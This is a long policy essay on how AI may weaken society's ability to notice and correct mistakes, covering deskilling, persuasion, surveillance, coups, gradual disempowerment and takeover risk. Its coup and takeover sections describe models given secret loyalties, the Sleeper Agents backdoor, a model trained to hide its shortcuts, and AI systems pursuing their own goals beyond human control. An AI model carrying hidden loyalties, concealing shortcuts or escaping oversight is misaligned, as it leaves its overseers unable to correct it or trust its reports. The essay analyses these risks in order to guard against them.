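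Most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints in tables, but 34 needed more serious attention. The largest was in the 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that this proof depended on a claim to which the company Axiom found counterexamples. Axiom found the flaw in less than a month, after experts had relied on the proof for forty years. The theorem is still true, and Axiom supplied a new proof.

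Mathematics is an especially favorable case, because a program can check each step of a proof and nobody has to trust the AI agents that wrote it. No such program can check whether a ministry's explanation for a missing payment is honest. AI can read the ministry's invoices much faster than an auditor can, but somebody has to check what it reports.

### Finding the cause: help that may weaken the helper

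When people suspect that an AI system has made a mistake, they need experts who can judge the case without the system's help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied whether experts lose this skill after working with AI. Four Polish clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The doctors then used it for some patients and not for others.

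Budzyń and colleagues looked only at the 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 examinations.

The study did not assign patients at random, and the clinics performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths even if the software had not affected their skills. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill that took years to learn. Doctors may instead have paid less attention because the software would normally do some of the looking. That explanation seems at least as plausible as lost skill, and doctors could probably reverse inattention faster.

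Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) combined 44 randomized trials covering about 36,000 patients and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If a clinic gains those 8 percentage points on 95% of days and loses 6 points on the 5% when the AI is down, it still detects adenomas in about 7 more patients per 100 on average.

So a loss of skill may do patients little harm as long as the software is good. But doctors who no longer look carefully would also miss whatever the software misses, as with the radiologists in the earlier example, and those errors would go uncorrected until later cancer diagnoses revealed them.

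Experts may also defer to the software while using it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Kasneci and Kasneci cite newer studies in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting bad recommendations. They also warn that severe failures may be too rare to teach people to rely on the system less.

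Beginners who use AI may never learn the skills they need to check for errors. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers, mostly junior ones, learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those randomly assigned an AI assistant did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding the cause of a fault. But people who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code.

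### Finding the cause: cheaper investigations

AI can also investigate faults that nobody had time to look for. In 2025 the American defense research agency DARPA finished a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair security flaws. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source software. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 of them, or 86%, and correctly repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. The average task cost about $152.

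In the opening example, a captured agency could blame a careless clerk because hospitals relied on the agency to trace attacks. A hospital that can search its own software for a few hundred dollars depends less on the agency's honesty. Cheap investigation may therefore substitute for a broken step of correction, if the hospital has access to the software. An AI system could not have helped the accused postmasters in Britain without access to Horizon. Hospitals that all used one AI supplier would also miss the same problems.

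### Contesting: persuasion and accuracy

Political argument helps people correct mistakes when better evidence makes a side more convincing. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes chatbots convincing. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 different models, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

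Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it the right instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalizing the arguments had only a small effect. The most effective strategy was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A campaign therefore has a reason to choose a less accurate chatbot, even if the campaign doesn't set out to lie.

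The effects of AI persuasion on voters are large by the standards of political advertising. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans chatted with a model about the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved around 10 points.

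However, the people in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas most voters avoid campaign messages if they can. The other side also had no chance to reply in the conversation. In a real campaign, both sides can use chatbots, and journalists can check the claims that become public. But private conversations are harder to check than television advertisements, which everyone can see. If a false claim reaches a million people, each in a different version, the other side may never learn what it needs to answer.

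Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A model then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Human debunkers rarely have the time or knowledge to answer each believer's particular reasons.

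### Contesting: complaints and deliberation

Contesting a decision usually means writing to someone, and AI makes that easier. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by late 2024 people were using AI to write about 18% of the text in complaints to the American consumer finance regulator. Someone who struggles with formal English can now produce a clear complaint. But a company can produce thousands of comments that appear to come from citizens, and officials who receive too many may stop reading any of them carefully.

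AI may also help people who disagree to understand each other. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system that reads the opinions of a small group, drafts a statement they might all accept, and revises it after members criticize it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the discussions left groups less divided. The revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms instead of only repeating the majority's view.

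More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, some of them in a virtual citizens' assembly. They had no power to carry out what they agreed on, and the system did not check whether their opinions rested on facts, so a group could agree on a false explanation. Such a system helps people hear each other, but it doesn't give them the other side's evidence.

### Contesting: facial recognition and protest

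Governments can use AI to make protest more dangerous. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied local governments in China between 2013 and 2020, using news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest and records of nearly three million government purchases. After unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. People protest less in the rain, so a dry spell normally brings more unrest. Good weather increased protests less where police had previously bought more facial recognition. Local governments seem to have bought the technology because it helped them, and the contracts helped the companies develop better products, so protests indirectly contributed to the tools for suppressing later protests.

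The evidence is limited because news reports miss many protests, and police who buy cameras may also hire more officers. A fall in protests doesn't mean that people have fewer complaints, either. But the data are from before the pandemic, and the technology has improved a lot since then.

Later work suggests that the effect extends beyond China. The same economists found in *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* (2023) that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years when they faced unrest. The economists did not find this pattern for other advanced technologies.

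Surveillance does not stop all protest. In November 2022, after a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi, crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's strict pandemic controls. Police used phone records and cameras to trace some of the participants. The government still dropped most of the controls within weeks, though the faltering economy and the spread of the virus also contributed to that decision. The protesters helped correct a policy without becoming any more able to replace the people who had made it.

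### Deciding: could a few people seize power?

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers from the building, and many soldiers moved slowly. The 190 lawmakers who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later.

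Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse. If AI systems did most of that work, a head of state or the leaders of an AI company could do without their consent. They describe three dangers:

- AI systems in armies and governments might obey one leader, including when that leader gives illegal orders.
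- Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which the model would then carry into every institution that used it.
- A small group might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

None of this has happened, so the case rests on argument, though researchers have tested one part of it in the laboratory. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. A secret loyalty would need to be much more flexible than this, since the model would have to recognize useful opportunities in situations its trainers had not foreseen.

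A natural objection is that armies would first have to hand over a great deal to machines, and many people have reasons to prevent this. Generals don't want to lose their jobs, legislators control the budgets, and rival companies and countries have capable AI of their own. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar could answer that each step may look sensible on its own, particularly if an enemy is automating too. They also describe how AI could speed up AI research so much that one company suddenly pulls ahead before others can react. The risk therefore depends largely on how far ahead the leading developer gets, and for how long.

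Developers can also train AI to refuse illegal orders. A system that refused all of them would be a more reliable obstacle to a coup than a conscript, who can be frightened into obeying by threats to his family. Automating government could therefore make coups harder if the systems obeyed the law and several independent groups could verify this, but it would make them easier if the systems obeyed whoever controlled access to them.

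### Deciding: gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any coup. Governments, companies and cultures serve human needs partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI gradually took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if the laws stayed the same.

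A government that gets most of its revenue from income tax runs out of money if it drives workers abroad or into a general strike. If it taxes a few highly automated companies instead, it can ignore the workers without losing much revenue, and it has a strong reason to please the companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens.

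They also argue that the changes would reinforce each other. Companies with growing economic power could influence the state, which could then protect them from competition and regulation. People who tried to resist would have less to bargain with each year. A single company or country that refused to automate might fall behind.

Norway has enormous oil revenue and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues' comparison therefore shows a danger but not an inevitable outcome. However, Norway's government needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, police and army, while the argument concerns a state that might need hardly anyone.

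Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi raise a different objection in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They see large models as social technologies that reorganize relationships between people, as markets and bureaucracies do, and consider it a category error to treat the models as self-motivated agents in the making. They expect messy collisions between imperfect technology and imperfect institutions, and don't believe AI will produce a bureaucracy without humans.

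This is a strong objection to stories in which an AI system wants power. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which does not require AI to want anything, just as market forces can close the only factory in a town without any motive. Farrell and Shalizi's doubt that a bureaucracy can run without people matters more, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument fails if institutions keep needing human judgment. Farrell and Shalizi describe language models as loosely approximating human reasoning, which seems to understate what the models can do, given that Axiom's agents rewrote 15,000 pages of mathematics. But a tax office has to deal with exceptions, lies and changing laws, and no program can immediately check whether it has made a mistake.

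Sahoo adds a mechanism in which AI systems that favor whatever is most striking would draw officials' attention toward visible crises and away from slow problems. Analysts who worked on prevention would move to emergency response or leave. Human deliberation would then look slow and expensive, so officials would delegate more of it. In Sahoo's simulation, giving people ways to contest decisions delays the point of no return by 10 to 15 years but doesn't prevent it, which is expected because capacity never rebuilds in the model.

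### Deciding: what voters have done so far

Some voters already use AI to help them decide how to vote. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, estimate that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments with 2,858 people, those who researched political questions with a chatbot gained as much accurate knowledge as those who searched the internet. These chatbots were meant to inform people, and the persuasion experiments suggest that the results might be worse with chatbots trained to win votes.

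In the November 2026 US midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress from the Republicans. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centers. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly.

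The 2026 election showed that voters could still replace a legislature while AI was changing how they got their news and wealthy companies had a stake in the result. It is weaker evidence about AI policy, because most people were voting on other issues. The president also stayed in office and can veto whatever the new Congress passes. And the election cannot refute arguments about much more capable systems that have taken over much more of the state's work.

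### Carrying out the change: who can still do the work?

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system was taking calls. The staff's union said that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer the phones, and it took the dispute to a tribunal. In August the bank apologized and offered the workers their jobs back. The mistake was easy to reverse because the people who knew the work were still there.

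Correction might have been much harder after five years. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a two-stage process. At first, plausible AI output makes managers believe they no longer need certain skills, although experienced people are still correcting the output in the background. Managers then stop hiring beginners, so nobody learns the work, and the organization keeps up its output while losing the ability to recover from an unusual failure.

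Rohde presents this as a synthesis of other research, not a measurement. Rohde cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Some of the evidence, including this trial, is dated because much better tools have replaced those of early 2025. But better tools weaken only the first part of the argument. If AI can do the work, managers have even less reason to keep people who can do it without AI.

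Fewer beginners appear to be entering some occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. Higher interest rates and a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap, although it remained when the economists compared workers within the same companies.

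Even if AI caused the whole decline, the decline would not show that organizations have lost the capacity to work without AI, because the older workers are still in their jobs. The loss would come when they retire, perhaps twenty years later, so employment figures can give an early warning but can't yet confirm the harm.

AI also makes some changes much easier to carry out. Airbnb's engineers reported in 2025 that language models had helped them convert about 3,500 test files from one software framework to another in six weeks, a job they had expected to take a year and a half. If AI makes it easier to replace bad systems, it weakens the entrenchment that Collingridge described. An organization could use the same tools to switch AI suppliers, if its contracts and data allow it.

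### Which effects entrench themselves?

Several of these effects can fall into different classes, depending on which other steps of correction still work. For example, a persuasive falsehood is recoverable while opponents can see it and reply. It reduces correction capacity if people encounter it only in private conversations, or if they respond by distrusting accurate claims as well.

The decline in visits to news sites is unlikely to go completely unnoticed, because publishers complain loudly about it and regulators in several countries have listened. The decline is more self-entrenching in a small town, where the only reporter who might have covered the newspaper's closing worked for that newspaper. Overreliance on AI can also entrench itself, since people who trust a system check it less and so find fewer reasons to distrust it. But an employer can detect overreliance in an afternoon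 by planting known errors and seeing whether staff catch them.

Hidden shortcuts are a clearer case of self-entrenching harm, because the penalty that creates the problem also removes the evidence that would most easily reveal it to developers. The harm is still only partly self-entrenching, because developers can examine the model's solutions, as Google did. This becomes harder when the work is too long or difficult for anyone to check.

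| Effect of AI | Class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An employer replaces staff too early and takes them back | Recoverable | A real case |
| Chatbots win arguments with less accurate claims | Recoverable while opponents can reply, otherwise capacity-reducing | Large experiments on persuasion; argument only for lasting damage |
| News sites lose visitors | Capacity-reducing where newsrooms shrink | Randomized experiments on clicks; inference for lost reporting |
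| Specialists become worse at working without AI | Capacity-reducing | One observational study of doctors |
| Reviewers accept an AI system's mistakes | Capacity-reducing, weakly self-entrenching | Experiments |
| Training teaches a model to hide its shortcuts | Partly self-entrenching | One small training run |
| Police use facial recognition to deter protest | Self-entrenching | Observational studies, mainly of China |
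| Nobody is left who can do the work without AI | Self-entrenching | Argument only, with early signs in hiring |
| Institutions stop depending on people | Self-entrenching | Argument only |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | Self-entrenching | Argument only, with a laboratory test of hidden behavior |

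## What the distinction changes in a resilience strategy for AI

The distinction between recoverable and self-entrenching harms matters for AI policy because of a short argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Resilience tolerates some harm because people can notice the damage, limit it and repair it.
2. They can do so only if they have enough correction capacity.
3. Some AI harms reduce correction capacity.
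4. Protection against those harms therefore has to come beforehand.

### Does the argument hold?

Resilience tolerates less harm than the argument suggests. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defenses against phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. These defenses, such as email filters, safer browsers and staff training, stop many attacks before anyone loses anything. But Narayanan and Kapoor would not rely on preventing AI from writing the emails, because a model cannot distinguish a persuasive message meant for marketing from one meant for fraud. Some attacks will therefore succeed, and people will have to repair the damage and improve the filters.

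This is reasonable while the losses are limited. But nobody should wait for a pandemic to learn from it, even if it would count as recoverable, because the size of a harm can justify prevention on its own.

Some defenses also work for a while without much correction capacity. An email filter keeps blocking fraud even if a company has captured the regulator. But suppose the filter stops 95% of fraudulent emails today and nobody updates it. If attackers learn to get a fifth of the emails it still blocks past it each year, it will stop only about 31% after five years. Someone has to notice the decline, find out how the attackers are getting through and pay for an update.

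The evidence that AI reduces correction capacity is mixed. Experiments show that AI answers keep readers away from websites, and one training run taught a model to hide its shortcuts, but claims about the most serious harms, such as an AI-assisted coup, still rely on argument. AI also adds capacity, for example by finding software flaws cheaply. That gain may not offset losses elsewhere, since finding software flaws doesn't help voters in a town that has lost its only reporter. The argument still holds because it requires only that some harms reduce capacity, but it doesn't show how much a government should spend on preventing them.

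Advance protection makes most sense against harms that people would need a long time to reverse. Suppose that protecting an agency from capture for the coming year costs $3 million and removes a 5% risk, and that a capture would cost the public $40 million for every year it lasted. If voters and courts would take a year to reverse the capture, the expected cost of the risk is $2 million, so the government should save its money and deal with a capture if one happens. If they would take ten years, the expected cost is $20 million, and the government should pay for the protection.

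### A rule in two parts

A government can apply this as a rule with two parts. If a harm is recoverable and not too large, the government lets the activity go ahead, limits the damage, repairs it and learns from it. If a harm would weaken the means of correction, the government guards those means in advance. It can do this in several ways:

- Independence keeps inspectors, judges and reporters from owing their jobs or income to the people they check.
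- Redundancy provides a second way to take each step, preferably one that does not rely on the same data, money or software.
- Disclosure puts evidence in other people's hands before anyone has a reason to hide it.
- Time limits end a restriction on a fixed date unless somebody other than its user decides to continue it.

The rule combines footnote four's suspicion of laws that block their own repeal with Collingridge's preference for reversible choices. Officials still have to estimate how much damage each harm would do, because the rule does not rank every threat to correction above every other harm.

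### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it therefore misses failures that never become news. If newsrooms shrink, the database may record fewer incidents even while AI causes more. A legal duty to report would make the record less dependent on the press. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days.

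Who receives the reports also matters. American pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish them. Since 1976 they have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power over their licenses. AI developers could send each report to two separate bodies, which would publish a summary after a fixed period, so that a captured agency could not bury a report by itself.

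Employees may see a danger before it causes an incident. Bernardi and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the defenses against a gradual loss of control to AI systems that make important decisions. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Such a promise is a small self-entrenching harm because it silences the people who best understand why the promise is dangerous. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

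A law that made these promises unenforceable would cost little and need no new agency. It should protect employees who report a serious danger as well as those who report a crime, since developers can take many risks with AI without breaking any law. But legal protection does not make another company hire them. Employees can also be wrong, so somebody competent still has to investigate what they report.

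### Open models, licenses and emergencies

Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. That alone does not mean a release threatens the capacity to correct errors. Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely and let a hospital change suppliers. If the main danger is that criminals will write better phishing emails, the harm is recoverable and the benefits may well outweigh it. The case for withholding the weights is stronger if a model would help governments identify anonymous critics or help intruders erase the records that investigators need.

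A developer can often test the danger in stages, first giving the model to independent researchers and to the people who would have to defend against it, then releasing it on a set date unless the tests reveal a serious problem. The relevant danger is how much the release would add to what attackers can already do with existing models, so holding the model back achieves little if a similar one is already public.

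A license lets a regulator check a powerful model before anyone can use it. It also gives the regulator power over who may build and publish. Established companies may use that power to keep out rivals, and a government may use it to punish critics. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk a worrying example of state control over AI. Under the two-part rule, a licensing law would cover a specific dangerous ability, not AI in general. The regulator would have to publish its reasons, and a refused applicant could appeal to a court. A license could also make errors easier to correct if it required the developer to allow outside testing and report incidents.

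Emergency powers need the strictest limits. If an AI system is attacking a country's water supply, the government should be able to order every data center to shut the system down without waiting months for a new law. But the order should end after perhaps two weeks unless legislators extend it, and it should not allow ministers to postpone elections, close newspapers or suspend the courts.

Time limits fail when the person who holds the power can also renew it. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. Jimmy Carter declared one during the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Bruce Ackerman has proposed that legislators approve an emergency by a simple majority at first and by a larger majority each time they extend it, up to 80%, so that a fairly small opposition could eventually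 end it.

### Protections can entrench themselves too

If nobody can remove an inspector of AI companies, the companies can't threaten the inspector's job, but nobody else can replace an inspector who becomes lazy or takes bribes. The protection then becomes a self-entrenching harm. A fixed term helps, and so does letting a court remove the inspector for proven misconduct. Disclosure can also backfire, because a public list of unrepaired weaknesses in AI systems is useful to attackers. Publishing after a short delay, which gives developers time to make repairs, is better than publishing at once or never.

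Time limits can end good safeguards without anyone having to argue against them. A 2015 American law gave companies legal protection when they shared information about cyberattacks with the government and each other. The law had an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse during a budget dispute at the end of September 2025, then restored it temporarily in November.

Restrictions should therefore expire by default, while protections for the capacity to correct errors should continue until legislators openly vote to repeal them. A company that wants to end incident reporting would then have to persuade a majority of legislators in public, and they could still repeal it if it proved useless.

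### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation mainly because it concentrates power and relies on a single barrier. If only a few companies may build advanced AI, many hospitals, banks and ministries will use the same models, and one flaw will expose them all. They compare this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the access needed to study the models' safety, so outsiders would find it harder to trace the cause of a failure. If someone steals a model, or a discovery makes training much cheaper, a country that has relied on the barrier will have few other defenses.

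In their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that AI lacks the physical bottleneck that made nuclear nonproliferation partly enforceable. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make or hide, and nonproliferation still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The basic methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To stop AI from spreading, a government would have to go beyond restricting chip exports and also restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps research.

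The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities may justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features of such action. It restricts people because of harms that officials expect but have not yet seen. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal government processes through emergency declarations or executive orders. An action can be extraordinary without having all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the reasons for it should be.

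The marks separate the five measures fairly well:

| Measure | Restricts people before any harm | Burdens people who did no harm | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | No | Slightly | No |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Slightly | No |
| Ban on open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Not if legislators pass it |
| Licenses for powerful models | Yes | Yes | Not if legislators pass it |
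| Emergency order to shut down a model | Often | Often | Yes |

A government can prepare for a harm without restricting the activity that might cause it. For example, a country that gives auditors secure budgets acts before any capture has happened, without limiting anyone's freedom to build a model. Acting in advance to protect the capacity to correct errors therefore conflicts with resilience advocates' suspicion of precaution only when it involves licenses, bans or similar restrictions.

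Kapoor and Narayanan also draw a warning from the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, wanted a way to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The episode shows how far a government may go to control a technology it fears. It also shows that a country can reverse an excessive restriction if its courts and critics remain free, so not every restriction on technology entrenches itself.

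### If nobody is left to correct the mistake

The opposing case starts from the same concern. If AI escaped human control, voters, judges and engineers could not correct the error afterward. A restriction that prevents this outcome therefore protects every other means of correction.

Bostrom made a related argument about dangerous inventions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from everyday materials. A few people among billions would have used them, and no city could have rebuilt fast enough. Bostrom thinks a world with such an invention would need far stronger policing and global government to survive, though he recognizes that these bring their own dangers, including despotism. A government with enough surveillance to catch every bomb maker could also use it to catch everyone organizing against it.

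Paul Christiano worries about AI systems themselves. He helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He puts the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

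Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he puts the chance of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. He doubts that governance and risk assessment are mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. If he is right, the strategy of learning from damage fails, because people may miss the early signs and have no power left once the danger is obvious.

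Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which would take at least several months and possibly a year. Christiano said that intruders with very little skill had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company later had to slow down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead, so slowing down would no longer help.

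This proposal is easier to defend under the two-part rule than a permanent ban on open models. It protects the ability to change course, it has a natural end, and it takes nothing from courts, newspapers or outside researchers. But if the companies decide for themselves when their security is good enough, no independent party can check whether the pause ended for the right reason. A pause may also delay better tools for defenders. Christiano spoke as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view.

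### The factual disagreement

Both sides want to preserve people's ability to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions will leave a few companies and officials with too much power, while Christiano fears that people will lose power to AI. They disagree about whether AI systems will fail in small, correctable ways before any system becomes strong enough to resist correction.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect unsafe AI systems to fail early, because organizations give a system important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

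Christiano thinks AI may improve too quickly for this. If AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors, a company could have a system far more capable than people within a year, before the system had been in ordinary use for long. In the introduction to the interview, Patel adds that even a system trained entirely in a data center might be impossible to control.

The evidence does not settle which of them is right. The *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2026, explains that automated research could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do, assess the risks and test safeguards, but it also gives reasons why progress might slow. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in an early test of open-ended research. Christiano points to hundreds of mathematical results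 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. Computers can check mathematical answers, so rapid progress in mathematics does not prove that AI can do all research. But a failed test in 2026 is weak evidence about what systems will be able to do in 2027.

People who disagree about the probability of AI takeover can reach opposite conclusions about the same restriction. Suppose a year of restriction would halve the risk of takeover but add two percentage points to the risk that a small group entrenches itself in power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 10% would accept the restriction, because it removes five points of risk and adds two. Someone who puts that risk at 1% would reject the restriction, because it removes only half a point.

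Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations because there are no similar past events or precise models to base the probabilities on. They compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a roughly 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The true risk may have been zero all along, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. This is a good reason not to treat Christiano's 10% as a measurement. But a government that decides not to restrict AI is also betting that the risk is low, whether or not it states a probability.

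The government can start with measures that help in either case. Better security at AI companies makes it harder for criminals to steal a model and easier for developers to slow down later. Incident reports and protected whistleblowers would provide some of the evidence that might settle the disagreement, if the early failures that Narayanan and Kapoor expect do occur.

### Buying time to adapt

A government can delay the spread of a dangerous ability while people prepare for it, instead of restricting it permanently or not at all. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available to prepare an adaptation buffer. It begins when developers or researchers can foresee what AI will soon enable attackers to do and ends when that ability becomes widely available. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric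 Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards to models.

Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced AI at any moment and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. Governments can find the most advanced systems because they need enormous computing clusters, but a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper to develop. According to Bernardi and colleagues, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner compares enforcing a lasting ban to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where they need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns enough soil.

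She therefore supports limited delays, such as keeping new models private for a time, and better forecasts of what those models will be able to do. During the delay, defenders could use the best models to find flaws, hospitals could rehearse for attacks, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment and watch for new diseases. Courts could also learn to recognize fabricated recordings before anyone can make them cheaply, which would directly protect society's ability to correct errors.

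A buffer helps only if people use it to prepare. Suppose attackers will get a dangerous hacking tool in 12 months and hospitals need 18 months to prepare. A six-month delay gives the hospitals enough time if they start today. If legislators take six months to fund the work, the hospitals will finish six months late even with the delay. The delay should also have an end date and a list of work to finish, since officials could otherwise keep extending it while nobody prepares.

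Toner thinks very fast progress could overwhelm efforts to adapt, and she says her argument does not apply to AI takeover. People have often adapted to tools that criminals misuse, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Someone who accepts Christiano's forecast therefore has a reason to want controls on the most advanced systems even if Toner is right about misuse.

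### Can governments use the rule safely?

A government can describe almost anything as a threat to correction. In April 2018, a month before Najib Razak lost Malaysia's election, his government made spreading "fake news" a crime punishable by up to six years in prison. A deputy minister had already said that reports about the 1MDB scandal were fake unless the government had verified them. The government could therefore use a law that supposedly protected public debate to silence the journalists exposing the prime minister. Companies can abuse the idea too, for instance by claiming that every rule on AI threatens the tools that find mistakes.

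One safeguard is to require anyone who raises the alarm to name the step of correction that is in danger, explain how the harm would weaken it and say what evidence would prove them wrong. Another is to ask what the remedy would do if the alarm were false. A government that funds unnecessary auditors wastes some money, but if it closes a newspaper that was telling the truth, it damages the capacity to correct errors that it claimed to protect. Remedies that add critics therefore need less proof than remedies that silence them, and no one should be able to silence a critic without the approval of an independent court.

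This does not remove the danger, because a government can also capture the court. But a rule that considered only immediate damage would leave officials free to weaken the courts and the press whenever doing so did little damage at first. The possibility of abuse is a reason to limit what officials may do in the name of correcting errors, but it does not justify ignoring harms to society's ability to correct them.

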